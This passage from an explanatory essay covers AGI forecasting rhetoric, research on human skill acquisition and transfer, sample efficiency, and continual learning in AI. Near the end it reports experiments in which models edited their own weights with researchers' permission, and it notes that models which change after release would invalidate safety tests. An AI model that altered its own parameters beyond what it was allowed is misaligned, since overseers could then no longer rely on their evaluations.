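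The events of 2025 give this some support. Many forecasters postponed their dates for AGI that year, yet the four largest spenders still planned to raise their capital spending by 77%. But their customers were also buying more AI services, which is an ordinary reason to build data centres. The theory also fits some promises better than others. Amodei's predicted date of 2026 or 2027 and Legg's of 2028 are close enough for readers to check.

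Barkett compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's much longer *Machines of Loving Grace*. He found that both men deny being prophets but still make prophecies, present AGI as the next stage of history, acknowledge risks but remain optimistic, and imply that companies like theirs are indispensable. Because rivals have good reason to sound different, he attributes the similarity partly to their companies' position.

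Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett accepts that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance. He doesn't compare them with essays by people who had nothing to sell. Good, who had no AI company, opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so at least some of this rhetoric comes from the idea of AGI itself.

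The AI Now Institute says that constantly presenting AGI as near has a "market-preserving function", because it keeps investment flowing to the few companies that already control the data and computing power. It also says that governments can use AGI's apparent inevitability as an excuse not to regulate existing systems. Its historical example is the Strategic Computing Initiative. The American government spent about $1 billion on this programme from 1983 because it hoped for broad advances in machine intelligence and feared Japanese competition, but the programme did not produce those advances.

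The Strategic Computing Initiative also counts against the stronger versions of the criticism, because its grand promise and large budget were not enough to achieve its goals. Self-driving cars are a similar case. Thais recalls that Elon Musk called them "almost...a solved problem" in 2015 and that Jensen Huang said in 2017 that the vision could be realised "right now". Driverless taxis now operate in several cities, but despite heavy investment they arrived years later than the two men implied.

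### Separating a correct forecast from a self-fulfilling one

Defenders of the scaling forecasts can reply that the systems did improve. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely. Enthusiastic investors can fund a training run, but their enthusiasm doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. Expectations alone therefore don't explain the improvement, though they may explain its timing.

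A scaling forecast combines predictions of how much companies will spend and what that spending will achieve. For example, a forecaster might expect compute to grow 100-fold in four years and each tenfold increase to add 10 points to a test score, so that a score of 40 would rise to 60. Belief in the forecast can bring about the spending, but it has much less influence over what a given amount of spending achieves.

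| Actual growth in compute | Actual score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 60 | 10 |
| 10,000-fold | 60 | 5 |
| 10-fold | 50 | 10 |

The second forecast is right about the date only because companies spent far more than the forecaster expected, much as chip makers kept Moore's law going by hiring more researchers. The third is wrong about the date, although the forecaster understood the technology. The first is right about both the date and the technology, but it might still have persuaded companies to buy the compute, so a forecast can be both correct and self-fulfilling.

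Judging a forecast requires comparing results with the inputs behind them as well as with the predicted dates. Spending was close to Cotra's estimates, but algorithms improved much faster than she estimated, so extra spending alone doesn't explain how far AI progress exceeded her forecast. Some of the spending did, however, pay for the research that improved the algorithms.

Gains that nobody aimed for are also informative. OpenAI didn't train GPT-3 for the 42 benchmarks on which larger models did better, so the company's expectations can't have directed the improvement towards those tasks. By contrast, if companies expect AI to automate programming and therefore buy hundreds of thousands of programming exercises for reinforcement learning, rapid progress in programming partly reflects that choice. It is weaker evidence of how soon the same systems will manage work for which nobody built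 exercises.

Even forecasts that came before the money, and so could not have been an excuse for spending it, may not be independent. Legg read Kurzweil's forecast, made a similar one, and then co-founded DeepMind, which did a great deal to bring the predicted systems closer.

A sharp fall in investment would be a better test of the scaling forecasts. If they are correct, progress should slow by roughly as much as they predict for the lost compute. If it hardly slowed, much of the spending was unnecessary. Giving a rival method the same money, people and time would also show whether scaling won because it was better or because it attracted funding first, but so far nobody has offered to fund this.

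## How people become competent

Sutskever's fourth premise is that people have a foundation of skills and otherwise rely on continuing to learn. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how people acquire skills, and most of their findings support this premise. But the same research casts some doubt on his related claim that people are far better than models at applying what they learn in one setting to another.

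### From slow steps to automatic skill

Anderson writes in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1981) that any significant mental skill takes at least a hundred hours to learn reasonably well. After that long, a programming student can still do only fairly simple things, and a first language takes tens of thousands of hours.

The psychologist Paul Fitts described three stages of learning in 1964. At first, people think through every step and often recite the instructions to themselves. Then they gradually get rid of their mistakes and stop reciting. Finally, they perform the skill automatically, and may keep improving slightly for years.

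Anderson explained these stages with if-then rules, each of which stands for one step of thought. He needed 12 of them to describe how someone adds up columns of figures. Applied to a learner driver changing gear, his theory works roughly like this:

1. The instructor tells her to press the clutch, move the lever and release the clutch. She stores these instructions as facts and has to recall each one in turn, which leaves little attention for the road.
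2. With practice, she merges steps that always follow one another into a single rule. The facts become part of the rule, so she no longer has to recall them.
3. Further practice adjusts when she uses the rule. She learns that it works in other cars but is a bad idea in the middle of a sharp bend, and each success makes the rule stronger and faster.

People become less flexible as they gain this speed. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published a set of puzzles in which people measured out water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several puzzles with the same solution, most people used it again to get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3, though they could have just filled the 23-unit jar and poured off 3. According to Anderson's theory, they had merged the whole sequence into one rule and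 no longer considered the steps separately.

### Practice curves

People get faster with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly. For many years psychologists summed this up in the power law of practice:

T = T₁ × N^(−b)

T is the time the Nth attempt takes, T₁ is the time the first attempt takes, and b sets how quickly the learner speeds up. If b is 0.4, each doubling of practice cuts the time by about a quarter, because 2^(−0.4) is about 0.76.

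| Attempt | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 76 |
| 4 | 57 |
| 8 | 44 |
| 100 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 6 |

The second attempt is 24 seconds faster than the first, but going from 500 attempts to 1,000 saves only two seconds. The scaling law that Kaplan's team found for language models has the same form, but each doubling of compute lowers the loss by only about 3%.

The power law became famous in 1981, when Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found that it fitted all 15 data sets they examined better than an exponential curve. On an exponential curve, a learner closes the same fraction of the remaining gap with every attempt. *Playing off the curve* gives the example of chess players who each year gain about 20% of the rating points they still lack. A player who starts at 1,000 and is approaching 1,500 would gain 100 points in the first year, 80 in the second and 64 in the third.

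But Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged across the learners in each experiment. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) explains how an average can follow a power law when none of the individuals do. Suppose two people start equally far from their best possible times, and one closes half of the remaining gap in each session while the other closes a tenth. Their average gap shrinks by 30% in the first session and 24% in the second, but by only about 10% in the eleventh, when nearly all of the remaining gap belongs to the slower learner. The rate at which the average gap shrinks falls, as it would under a power law, even though each person's own rate stays constant.

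In 2000 Andrew Heathcote and colleagues fitted curves to each person separately in 17 sets of data and found that an exponential fitted most people better than a power law. Evans and colleagues later added a delay to the formula, because some learners improve slowly until they find a better method, and this version fitted best in most of the experiments. However, Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 individual curves and found that several power laws joined end to end fitted much better than a single one. People typically got briefly worse at a join and then did better than before, as one would expect if they had changed their method.

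All of these experiments used tasks that stayed the same. A new manager has no fixed task to repeat, so practice curves are of little use for predicting how long she will take to become good at her job.

### What chess experts know

Herbert Simon, who had expected a computer to be world chess champion by 1967, later studied what human players know. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed three players, ranging from a master to a novice, a series of positions for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. In tests like this, masters can reproduce a position from a real game almost perfectly, while good amateurs get about half of the pieces right and novices about a third.

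When the experimenters put the same pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared. Everyone recalled only three or four pieces, fewer than novices had managed with real positions. So masters remembered real positions better because they recognised familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks, not because they had better memories in general. They could remember a whole group as easily as a beginner remembers one piece.

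Chase and Simon identified the chunks from the players' timing. A player would place several related pieces quickly, pause, and then start another group. *Expert Chess Memory* repeated the work with new players and confirmed that a pause of about two seconds marks the boundary between chunks, though its masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study. Later researchers also found that strong players do slightly better than weak ones even on random boards, probably because a few familiar patterns appear by chance. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes the same advantage for random material among experts more generally.

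By the usual estimate, a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks, or familiar patterns of pieces. Someone who learned them over ten years would average about 14 a day. This fits Sutskever's view that people build up competence over a long time. But it doesn't show that a machine must take as long, since pre-training also gives a language model a large store of patterns, and does so much faster.

### Whether skills transfer

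Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on performance at another. Psychologists call it near transfer if the tasks are similar, such as using two different word processors, and far transfer if they are very different, such as playing chess and doing arithmetic.

Around 1900 many schools taught Latin partly because teachers believed it trained the mind for everything else. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested that kind of belief in 1901. They had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles until they were good at it, then gave them larger rectangles and other shapes. The practice helped much less with these, and by varying amounts. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that training in one task improves another only as far as the two share elements.

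In *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989), Singley and Anderson studied transfer in text editing and calculus, treating Anderson's if-then rules as the elements that tasks share. People learned a new text editor faster the more rules it had in common with one they already knew.

Claims of far transfer have kept coming back, and Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet collected the evidence for several of them in 2016 and 2017. The figures below are in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.34 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

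| Training | Average effect on other abilities | Effect in the most careful studies |
|---|---|---|
| Chess lessons | 0.34 | Too few to say |
| Music lessons | 0.16 | About zero |
| Memory exercises for children | 0.12 (0.46 on similar memory tasks) | About zero |

The careful studies gave the comparison group another new activity. Otherwise, chess pupils may do better only because they have an enthusiastic visitor and know that someone expects them to improve. In a trial in 100 English primary schools, published in 2016, chess lessons made no difference to pupils' mathematics results a year later.

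These findings complicate Sutskever's view that models generalise dramatically worse than people. Reinforcement learning on mathematics barely improved models' performance on logic puzzles, but chess lessons don't seem to improve children's mathematics much either. The research also suggests that his second student, who practised competitive programming for only 100 hours, would have the better career because she had most of her ability before she started practising. If people have an advantage over models, it is more likely that they learn each new thing faster and more reliably.

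### What schooling adds

School involves much more training than a course of chess lessons, and it does raise general test scores. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ by one to five points, on a scale where 15 points is one standard deviation.

The estimated gain from an extra year of school depended on the method. Studies that adjusted for people's earlier test scores gave about 1.2 points, and studies of children born just before or after the cut-off date for starting school gave about 5.2. Those children were mostly still at school, so some of their gain may have faded later. The most convincing studies used reforms that forced a whole generation to stay at school longer, and gave about 2.1 points.

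Schooling could have this effect without any far transfer. Pupils learn vocabulary, arithmetic, reading and how to take a test. Intelligence tests draw on all of these, so many specific gains could add up to a higher total score. An earlier study by Ritchie and colleagues supports this explanation. They compared models of how education affected the test scores of about 1,000 Scots, who were tested at ages 11 and 70. In the model that fit the data best, education improved particular abilities directly, without raising *g*, the common factor in the scores.

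Psychologists also distinguish *fluid* ability (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) from *crystallised* ability (using knowledge and skills already learned). In 2015, Magnus Carlsson and colleagues separated the two using tests that the Swedish army gave young men at around 18, on dates close to random. Men with 180 more days of school scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on the crystallised tests, but no higher on the fluid ones. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains in both, however, so schooling may improve reasoning too.

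The two abilities also change differently with age. Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine reported in 2015 that the speed at which people process simple information peaks at about 18 or 19, while vocabulary keeps growing into the sixties. Many people are best at their jobs decades after their processing speed peaks, which is good evidence that they depend on continuing to learn.

### Words heard and miles driven

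Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People seem to be far more sample-efficient than machines. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or between 24 and 84 million by the age of 12. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

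Sutskever used driving as his example, citing Yann LeCun's remark that people learn to drive after ten hours of practice. That is optimistic, since Britain's driving-test agency says people who pass have had an average of about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven about 20 million miles on public roads by 2021, which would take 800,000 hours at 25 miles an hour. It had also driven billions of miles in simulation.

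A blog post, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, makes a similar comparison for the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar played against itself for 60,000 years of game time to reach the top league. The post's generous estimate for a human professional is 23 years of practice, which assumes 16 hours of play a day from birth to age 35.

| Skill | Person | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
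| Language | 24–84 million words | 2–15 trillion tokens | 24,000–625,000 |
| Driving | 10–67 hours | 800,000 hours on the road | 12,000–80,000 |
| StarCraft II | At most 23 years | 60,000 years | At least 2,600 |

These ratios don't compare learners with the same starting point and the same final skills. A language model trained on trillions of tokens learns dozens of languages, several programming languages, and a good deal of law and medicine, while a 12-year-old has learned one or two languages and knows little about law or medicine.

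Children also learn from more than words. LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through sight as there is in the text used to train a large language model. But much of that visual data is repetitive, and children who are born blind still learn to talk well, so sight can't be the main reason children need so few words.

A learner driver starts with about 17 years of watching things move. Sutskever recalled that by the age of five he could recognise cars well enough to drive. Waymo, meanwhile, used many of its miles to test its software rather than train it, and its cars have to be much safer than a teenager who has just passed the driving test. The company can also copy what one car learns to all the others.

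The figure for AlphaStar depends on whether one counts a single program or the whole population of programs, which learned by playing one another. DeepMind said that each program in an earlier version, which beat two professionals, had played for up to 200 years. Using that figure would reduce the ratio from 2,600 to about 9. People also learn from one another, by watching thousands of other players' games.

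In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a new video game. People took about two minutes to finish a simple game with ladders, keys and enemies, but about 20 minutes when the researchers redrew it so that none of the objects looked familiar. Much of what looked like fast learning was knowledge the players already had, though the experiment can't separate what they were born with from what they had learned.

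A company may not care that its system learns inefficiently if the system can practice in a game or driving simulator that runs thousands of times faster than real life. According to the blog post, however, many jobs have no simulator and too few records. Therapists rarely record their sessions, for example, and companies negotiate in private. This is a better argument than the ratios, because it identifies the work for which sample efficiency matters most.

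### Models trained on a child's share of text

Researchers can make the comparison fairer by training a model on only as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a contest to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. More than half of the text the organisers provide is transcribed speech, such as film subtitles and conversations with young children.

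The entrants took several tests. In one, BLiMP, the model is given two nearly identical sentences and has to assign a higher probability to the grammatical one, so guessing would score 50%. Another, GLUE, is a collection of tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

A third test, MSGS, measures what kind of rule a model tends to learn. Its examples might put "The big dog barked" in one group and "A dog barked" in the other. A model could learn to separate the groups by whether a sentence contains an adjective or by whether it contains the word "the". How it classifies "A big dog barked", which has an adjective but no "the", shows which rule it learned. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the superficial one.

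| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 84% | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| ELC-BERT, the winner | 100 million words | 85% | 78% | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Organisers' best baseline | 100 million words | 75% | 70% | 0.13 | 0.60 |

On BLiMP, the best entry scored only about three points below people. A model can therefore learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, and developers need trillions of words to teach it other things. The winner beat Llama 2 overall, but without the MSGS test Llama 2 would have been slightly ahead.

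The small models also had help that a child doesn't get. Warstadt and colleagues let entrants train on the same text repeatedly. Their own baselines went through it 20 times, or about 2 billion words in total. For GLUE, the small models had further training on labelled examples of each task, because the baselines did no better than chance without it. A ten-year-old can usually do an unfamiliar task after hearing the instructions once.

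Many entrants tried to imitate childhood more closely by starting with easy text and moving on to harder text, but this mostly didn't help. Adding pictures hasn't helped much either. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), no entry that used images beat the organisers' baselines, and entries that used more compute generally did better. Progress on the text-only contest may have slowed, since *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) still uses GPT-BERT, a design from 2024, as the model to beat.

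### Inherited knowledge or a better way of learning

Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain part of the human advantage. Our ancestors needed to see, hear and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may be born with a lot of useful information about how to do these things. But people didn't need algebra or computer programming until very recently. If they also learn these subjects quickly and reliably, he told Patel, they may just have "better machine learning, period".

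The size of the human genome supports his view. Its 750 million bytes are about a fiftieth of the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. So evolution could not have stored much detailed knowledge in it, but could have stored a good method for learning, which might take very little space.

People learn mathematics from far less material than a model is trained on, but they don't learn it quickly. Four hours a week for 38 weeks a year comes to more than 1,800 hours over 12 years of school. Teachers have had centuries to work out how to explain the subject, and many pupils still leave school unable to do much algebra.

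Skills that humans developed recently may also depend on much older abilities. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has argued that people learn to read by reusing a part of the brain that evolved to recognise objects. Mathematics may build on an inherited sense of space and on the ability to distinguish small quantities, which babies have. This is plausible for counting and geometry, but it is harder to see which ancient ability would make someone good at debugging a program.

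One of Sutskever's examples blurs his distinction between inherited knowledge and a better method. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions help people judge how well they are doing before they see the final result, as a learner driver does when she senses that she took a corner badly. He thinks evolution may have built in this ability. If so, the better method includes some inherited knowledge about what is worth wanting, which an engineer would have to supply or find a way to train.

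Sutskever also said that neurons might do more computing than researchers think, in which case people might learn better partly because they have more powerful hardware. He still takes human learning as proof that an efficient method exists.

A developer could test his view by training a model on no more text than a pupil has heard and read, and then teaching it school mathematics from the pupil's textbooks. If the model did as well as the pupil, people's inherited knowledge could not be essential to learning mathematics. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might lack either the inherited knowledge or the learning method.

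## Whether AI systems can keep learning after training

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it learns nothing lasting from its work. Developers could let the parameters change during use, but they mostly choose not to. One reason is that users could abuse this. Transformer points out that they could easily make such a model racist. Another reason is that training a finished model on something new tends to damage what it learned earlier.

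### What further training does to a network

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a small neural network could lose much of what it had learned when it was trained on something new, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. They trained the network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, such as 1 + 6, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. It learned these too, but after a single round of the new sums it could no longer answer the old ones reliably. People also forget when they learn something similar, but much less. In a 1959 experiment, people who learned one list of word pairs and then practised a conflicting list 20 times still remembered about half of the first.

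A neural network can forget earlier training when it learns something new because it uses the same weights for everything it has learned. Suppose a tiny network predicts the delivery charge for a parcel by adding one weight if the parcel is heavy and another if it is going abroad. Both weights start at zero. The network is first trained on a heavy parcel going abroad, which costs £10. Both weights affect the answer equally, so training raises each to 5. The network is then trained on a heavy parcel staying in the country, which costs £2. Only the "heavy" weight affects this answer, so training lowers it to 2. The network now predicts £7 for the first parcel instead of £10.

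| Training so far | "Heavy" weight | "Abroad" weight | Heavy, abroad (should be £10) | Heavy, at home (should be £2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lesson | 5 | 5 | £10 | £5 |
| First lesson, then second | 2 | 5 | £7 | £2 |
| Both lessons mixed together | 2 | 8 | £10 | £2 |

Weights of 2 and 8 fit both lessons, but training on the second lesson alone can't find them, because that lesson includes no parcels going abroad. In a language model, each of billions of weights may affect many skills.

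Developers can avoid much of the forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones. This takes more training as the old material grows, and a hospital that wants to teach a model its own procedures doesn't have the developer's original data. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes two other approaches, adding new capacity for each new skill and limiting how far important weights can move. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, does the latter by slowing changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Protecting old knowledge this way can make new learning harder. In the parcel example, it would hold the "heavy" weight near 5, and the network would then struggle to learn the £2 charge.

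A network can also lose its ability to learn. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues reported on networks that learned thousands of tasks in a row, each time learning to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. Accuracy on a new pair reached as high as 89% early on but fell to 77% by the 2,000th task, about what a much simpler linear network achieves. The researchers call this *loss of plasticity*. They tested the networks only on the task they had just learned, so the decline was not due to forgetting earlier tasks. Over time, many of the networks' units stopped responding to any input, and their weights grew so large that each adjustment made less difference.

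Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a few of the least useful units to random starting values, and networks trained this way kept learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton now calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The photograph experiment doesn't establish that, because it measured only how well networks learned new tasks, not how much they remembered of old ones.

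### Fast and slow memory in the brain

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by having two memory systems. The hippocampus records an experience immediately. It uses largely separate groups of neurons for different experiences, so a new memory does little harm to the others. The neocortex changes slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus replays recent experiences to the neocortex, especially during sleep, mixing them with older knowledge much as a developer mixes old and new training examples.

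Some of the evidence comes from Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed most of his hippocampus in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. He kept many of his childhood memories but could not form lasting memories of new events. In rats, neurons that fired together while the rat was exploring tend to fire together again in sleep, which is evidence of replay. But two systems can't account for all learning, because over three days Molaison got steadily better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he never remembered having done it before.

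Like Molaison, a deployed language model has a large store of old knowledge but no lasting record of recent events. It also doesn't improve with practice, as he did.

### What companies use instead

Companies have several ways to make up for this, and many products combine them.

| Method | What it keeps | Where it keeps it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The conversation and any documents in it | The model's current input | Everything goes when the session ends |
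| Notes and retrieval | Summaries, files and past conversations | A database outside the model | Limited to what can be written down and found again |
| Adapters | Adjustments for one task or customer | A small file of extra weights | Too small for a large new skill |
| Periodic retraining | Patterns in many people's use | The parameters of the next version | Slow, and says little about any one workplace |

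In-context learning can be surprisingly effective. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel described writing with a model that made bad suggestions for the first four paragraphs. It began to make good suggestions after he showed it his own rewrites, but it had lost this understanding of his style by the end of the session. Amodei told him on the podcast in early 2026 that in-context learning is like a person's learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens can hold what would take a person days or weeks to read.

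Amodei considers longer inputs an engineering problem. A model has to store intermediate results for every token in its input. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, these take up about a third of a megabyte per token, so a million tokens would need about 330 gigabytes, or more than four 80-gigabyte chips for a single user. The 100 million words that Amodei estimates a person hears in a lifetime would need several hundred chips. Newer designs store less per token, so inputs that long may well become affordable. Patel's other worry is that models get worse at using their input as it gets longer. Amodei replied that this can happen when developers train a model on short inputs and then let users give it long ones.

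Written notes last longer but leave things out. Patel compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions about what went wrong. No student would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. He had a similar problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which summarises a long session to save space. Claude Code would often undo an improvement he had worked out with it earlier, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

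Many jobs depend less on practice than playing the saxophone does. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* sets out a case that notes, retrieval and long inputs may be enough for any practical purpose, just as aeroplanes didn't need to flap their wings. The paper also accepts that the model itself stays frozen under all these methods. Programming is the best example. In an interview with Amodei in early 2026, Patel suggested that AI had advanced quickly in programming because the code serves as an external memory. He said he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei replied that in such cases reading can replace learning on the job. A new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can take it in as input.

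An adapter changes the model's behaviour without altering its original weights. In the usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developers freeze a table of weights and train a correction to add to it. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights. LoRA builds the correction by multiplying two narrow tables, one 4,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,000, which together contain only 64,000 numbers to train. This reduces the computing resources needed for training, but it also restricts what the correction can do. Dan Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA improved models less than full training did in programming and mathematics, but preserved more of their earlier abilities.

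Periodic retraining can be fast if the feedback is simple. The coding company Cursor reported in September 2025 that it was updating its autocomplete model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. So some deployed systems already learn from use, as social media recommendation algorithms have for years. But Cursor gets an immediate yes or no on hundreds of millions of short suggestions. A company that asks a model for a business plan may wait a year for a single result, and that result may depend more on the economy than on the plan.

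### Models that change their own parameters

Some researchers want a model to learn during use by changing its own parameters. SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT described in June 2025, has a model write its own study material:

1. The model reads a passage and writes down facts that follow from it.
2. A program uses LoRA to train a copy of the model on those facts.
3. The program tests the copy with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again.
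4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of material that led to good scores.

A model with 7 billion parameters answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passages alone and 47.0% after SEAL improved the training material. With material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, it answered 46.3%. But when the model trained on several passages one after another, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones, so SEAL does not solve catastrophic forgetting.

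Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, deals with forgetting more directly by letting parts of a network change at different speeds. Fast parts adapt to the text the model is processing, slower ones pick up more stable patterns, and the deepest hardly change, which is similar to the division of labour between the hippocampus and neocortex. According to IBM, Google's test model, Hope, predicted text and answered common-sense questions better than a standard transformer. It was also good at finding a single fact in a long document.

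Hope had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Google did not test whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He thinks that to learn at a human level, a system would need to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and add what it learns without overwriting old memories. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, also doubted his method would be enough.

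In February 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI described Doc-to-LoRA, in which a separate network reads a document and produces an adapter for it almost instantly, with no further training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports two experiments from that November in which models edited weights directly. In one, at MIT, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. In earlier research, random rewards had also greatly raised one model's mathematics score, so such a small edit may mostly have brought out an ability the model already had.

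In the other experiment, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, along with graded practice problems and a programming workspace. It could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight sessions it submitted three edits. The best raised its score on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another added 4 points. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November.

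Even a method that worked well would create a problem for safety testing. Companies test a model before release on the assumption that it won't change afterward. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning models depend on that assumption. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that if models keep learning, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. A company with a working method could therefore have good reasons not to release it.

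### How long the gap might last

In his June 2025 essay, Patel argued that people are useful workers mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and keep making small improvements. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him that even if AI progress stopped, companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on each task. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He relied mostly on his own experience. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to do simple language tasks for his podcast, and he still hired people to do them.

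He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He expected this to have an enormous effect, because copies of one model could do different jobs and pool what they learned. An *AI 2027* co-author replied that he expected the same ability by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up the research.

Ryan Greenblatt disputed Patel's view that reinforcement learning is unlike human learning. People on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, he wrote, and a model could do the same. He thought models were worse at this only in degree, because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt. He estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime, while a single training run would soon use 10^27. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person could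 therefore fit more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning into one such run. Greenblatt expects companies to automate AI research before models learn that efficiently, by using more data and compute to make up for poor learning.

He also thought other weaknesses limited models more than poor learning did. In mid-2025 they still failed at many programming tasks that take people three hours, which is too short for learning on the job to matter much. By early 2026 the best models had passed that length on METR's tasks, so poor learning may now explain more of what they can't do.

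Amodei said that continual learning may be easier than it seems in a July 2025 interview on the Big Technology Podcast (2025; Transformer dates it to August), in reply to Patel's essay. His exact words were more cautious than the summary. He said Anthropic had "maybe some evidence", but did not describe it. He argued by analogy with reasoning, which people had thought was a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, but which turned out to need only reinforcement learning and room for the model to write down its working. The analogy is a fair warning against assuming that a problem is hard because nobody has solved it, but it is not evidence about continual learning in particular.

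Amodei also argued that AI could transform the economy without continual learning, just as ten million Nobel laureates would still make many discoveries in biology if they could never learn from another textbook. In early 2026, Patel asked him when an AI video editor would be as good as a person who had worked with Patel for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, and called this a hunch with roughly even odds.

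His colleague Sholto Douglas made a bolder prediction on the *No Priors* podcast, that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 (gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026)). Work published by late November did not confirm this. Models could edit their own weights and sometimes improve at mathematics, but nobody had publicly demonstrated a large model that learned one new job after another without forgetting any. Douglas didn't define "satisfying", so a supporter might count better notes and longer inputs as a solution, and Anthropic may have unpublished results. So far the evidence better fits Patel's forecast in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies would release a partial version in 2026 and that human-level learning would take another five to ten years.

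Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks that continual learning needs a different kind of algorithm. He distinguishes keeping track of new information from acquiring new ways of thinking. He predicts that if developers removed all traces of linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several textbooks on the subject into its input, the model would fail to learn the subject. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first understand matrices and how to multiply them. It has only a fixed number of layers in which to do this before it produces the next token, and it starts again with the same weights for the token after that. A student with the same books can take months, and her brain changes as she reads.

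Critics reply that the model could write down each small insight in a form it could easily use later. These notes might then partly substitute for changes to its weights. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment. Success would show that a model can learn a deep new subject from its input alone.

If Byrnes is right, scaling up current models won't be enough, but the wait could still be short. Scott Alexander used a rule of thumb to estimate a 25% chance of a discovery as important as the transformer within three years. He applies the same rule to modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, and gets a 25% chance of an advance as important as deep learning within about five years. Alexander adds in Astral Codex Ten that it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT mostly because companies had to scale up, and they now have the computers. The next delay could plausibly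 be shorter if a new method runs well on existing chips. Byrnes expects very rapid progress once someone finds the right algorithm.

### ARC-AGI-3 and learning within a session

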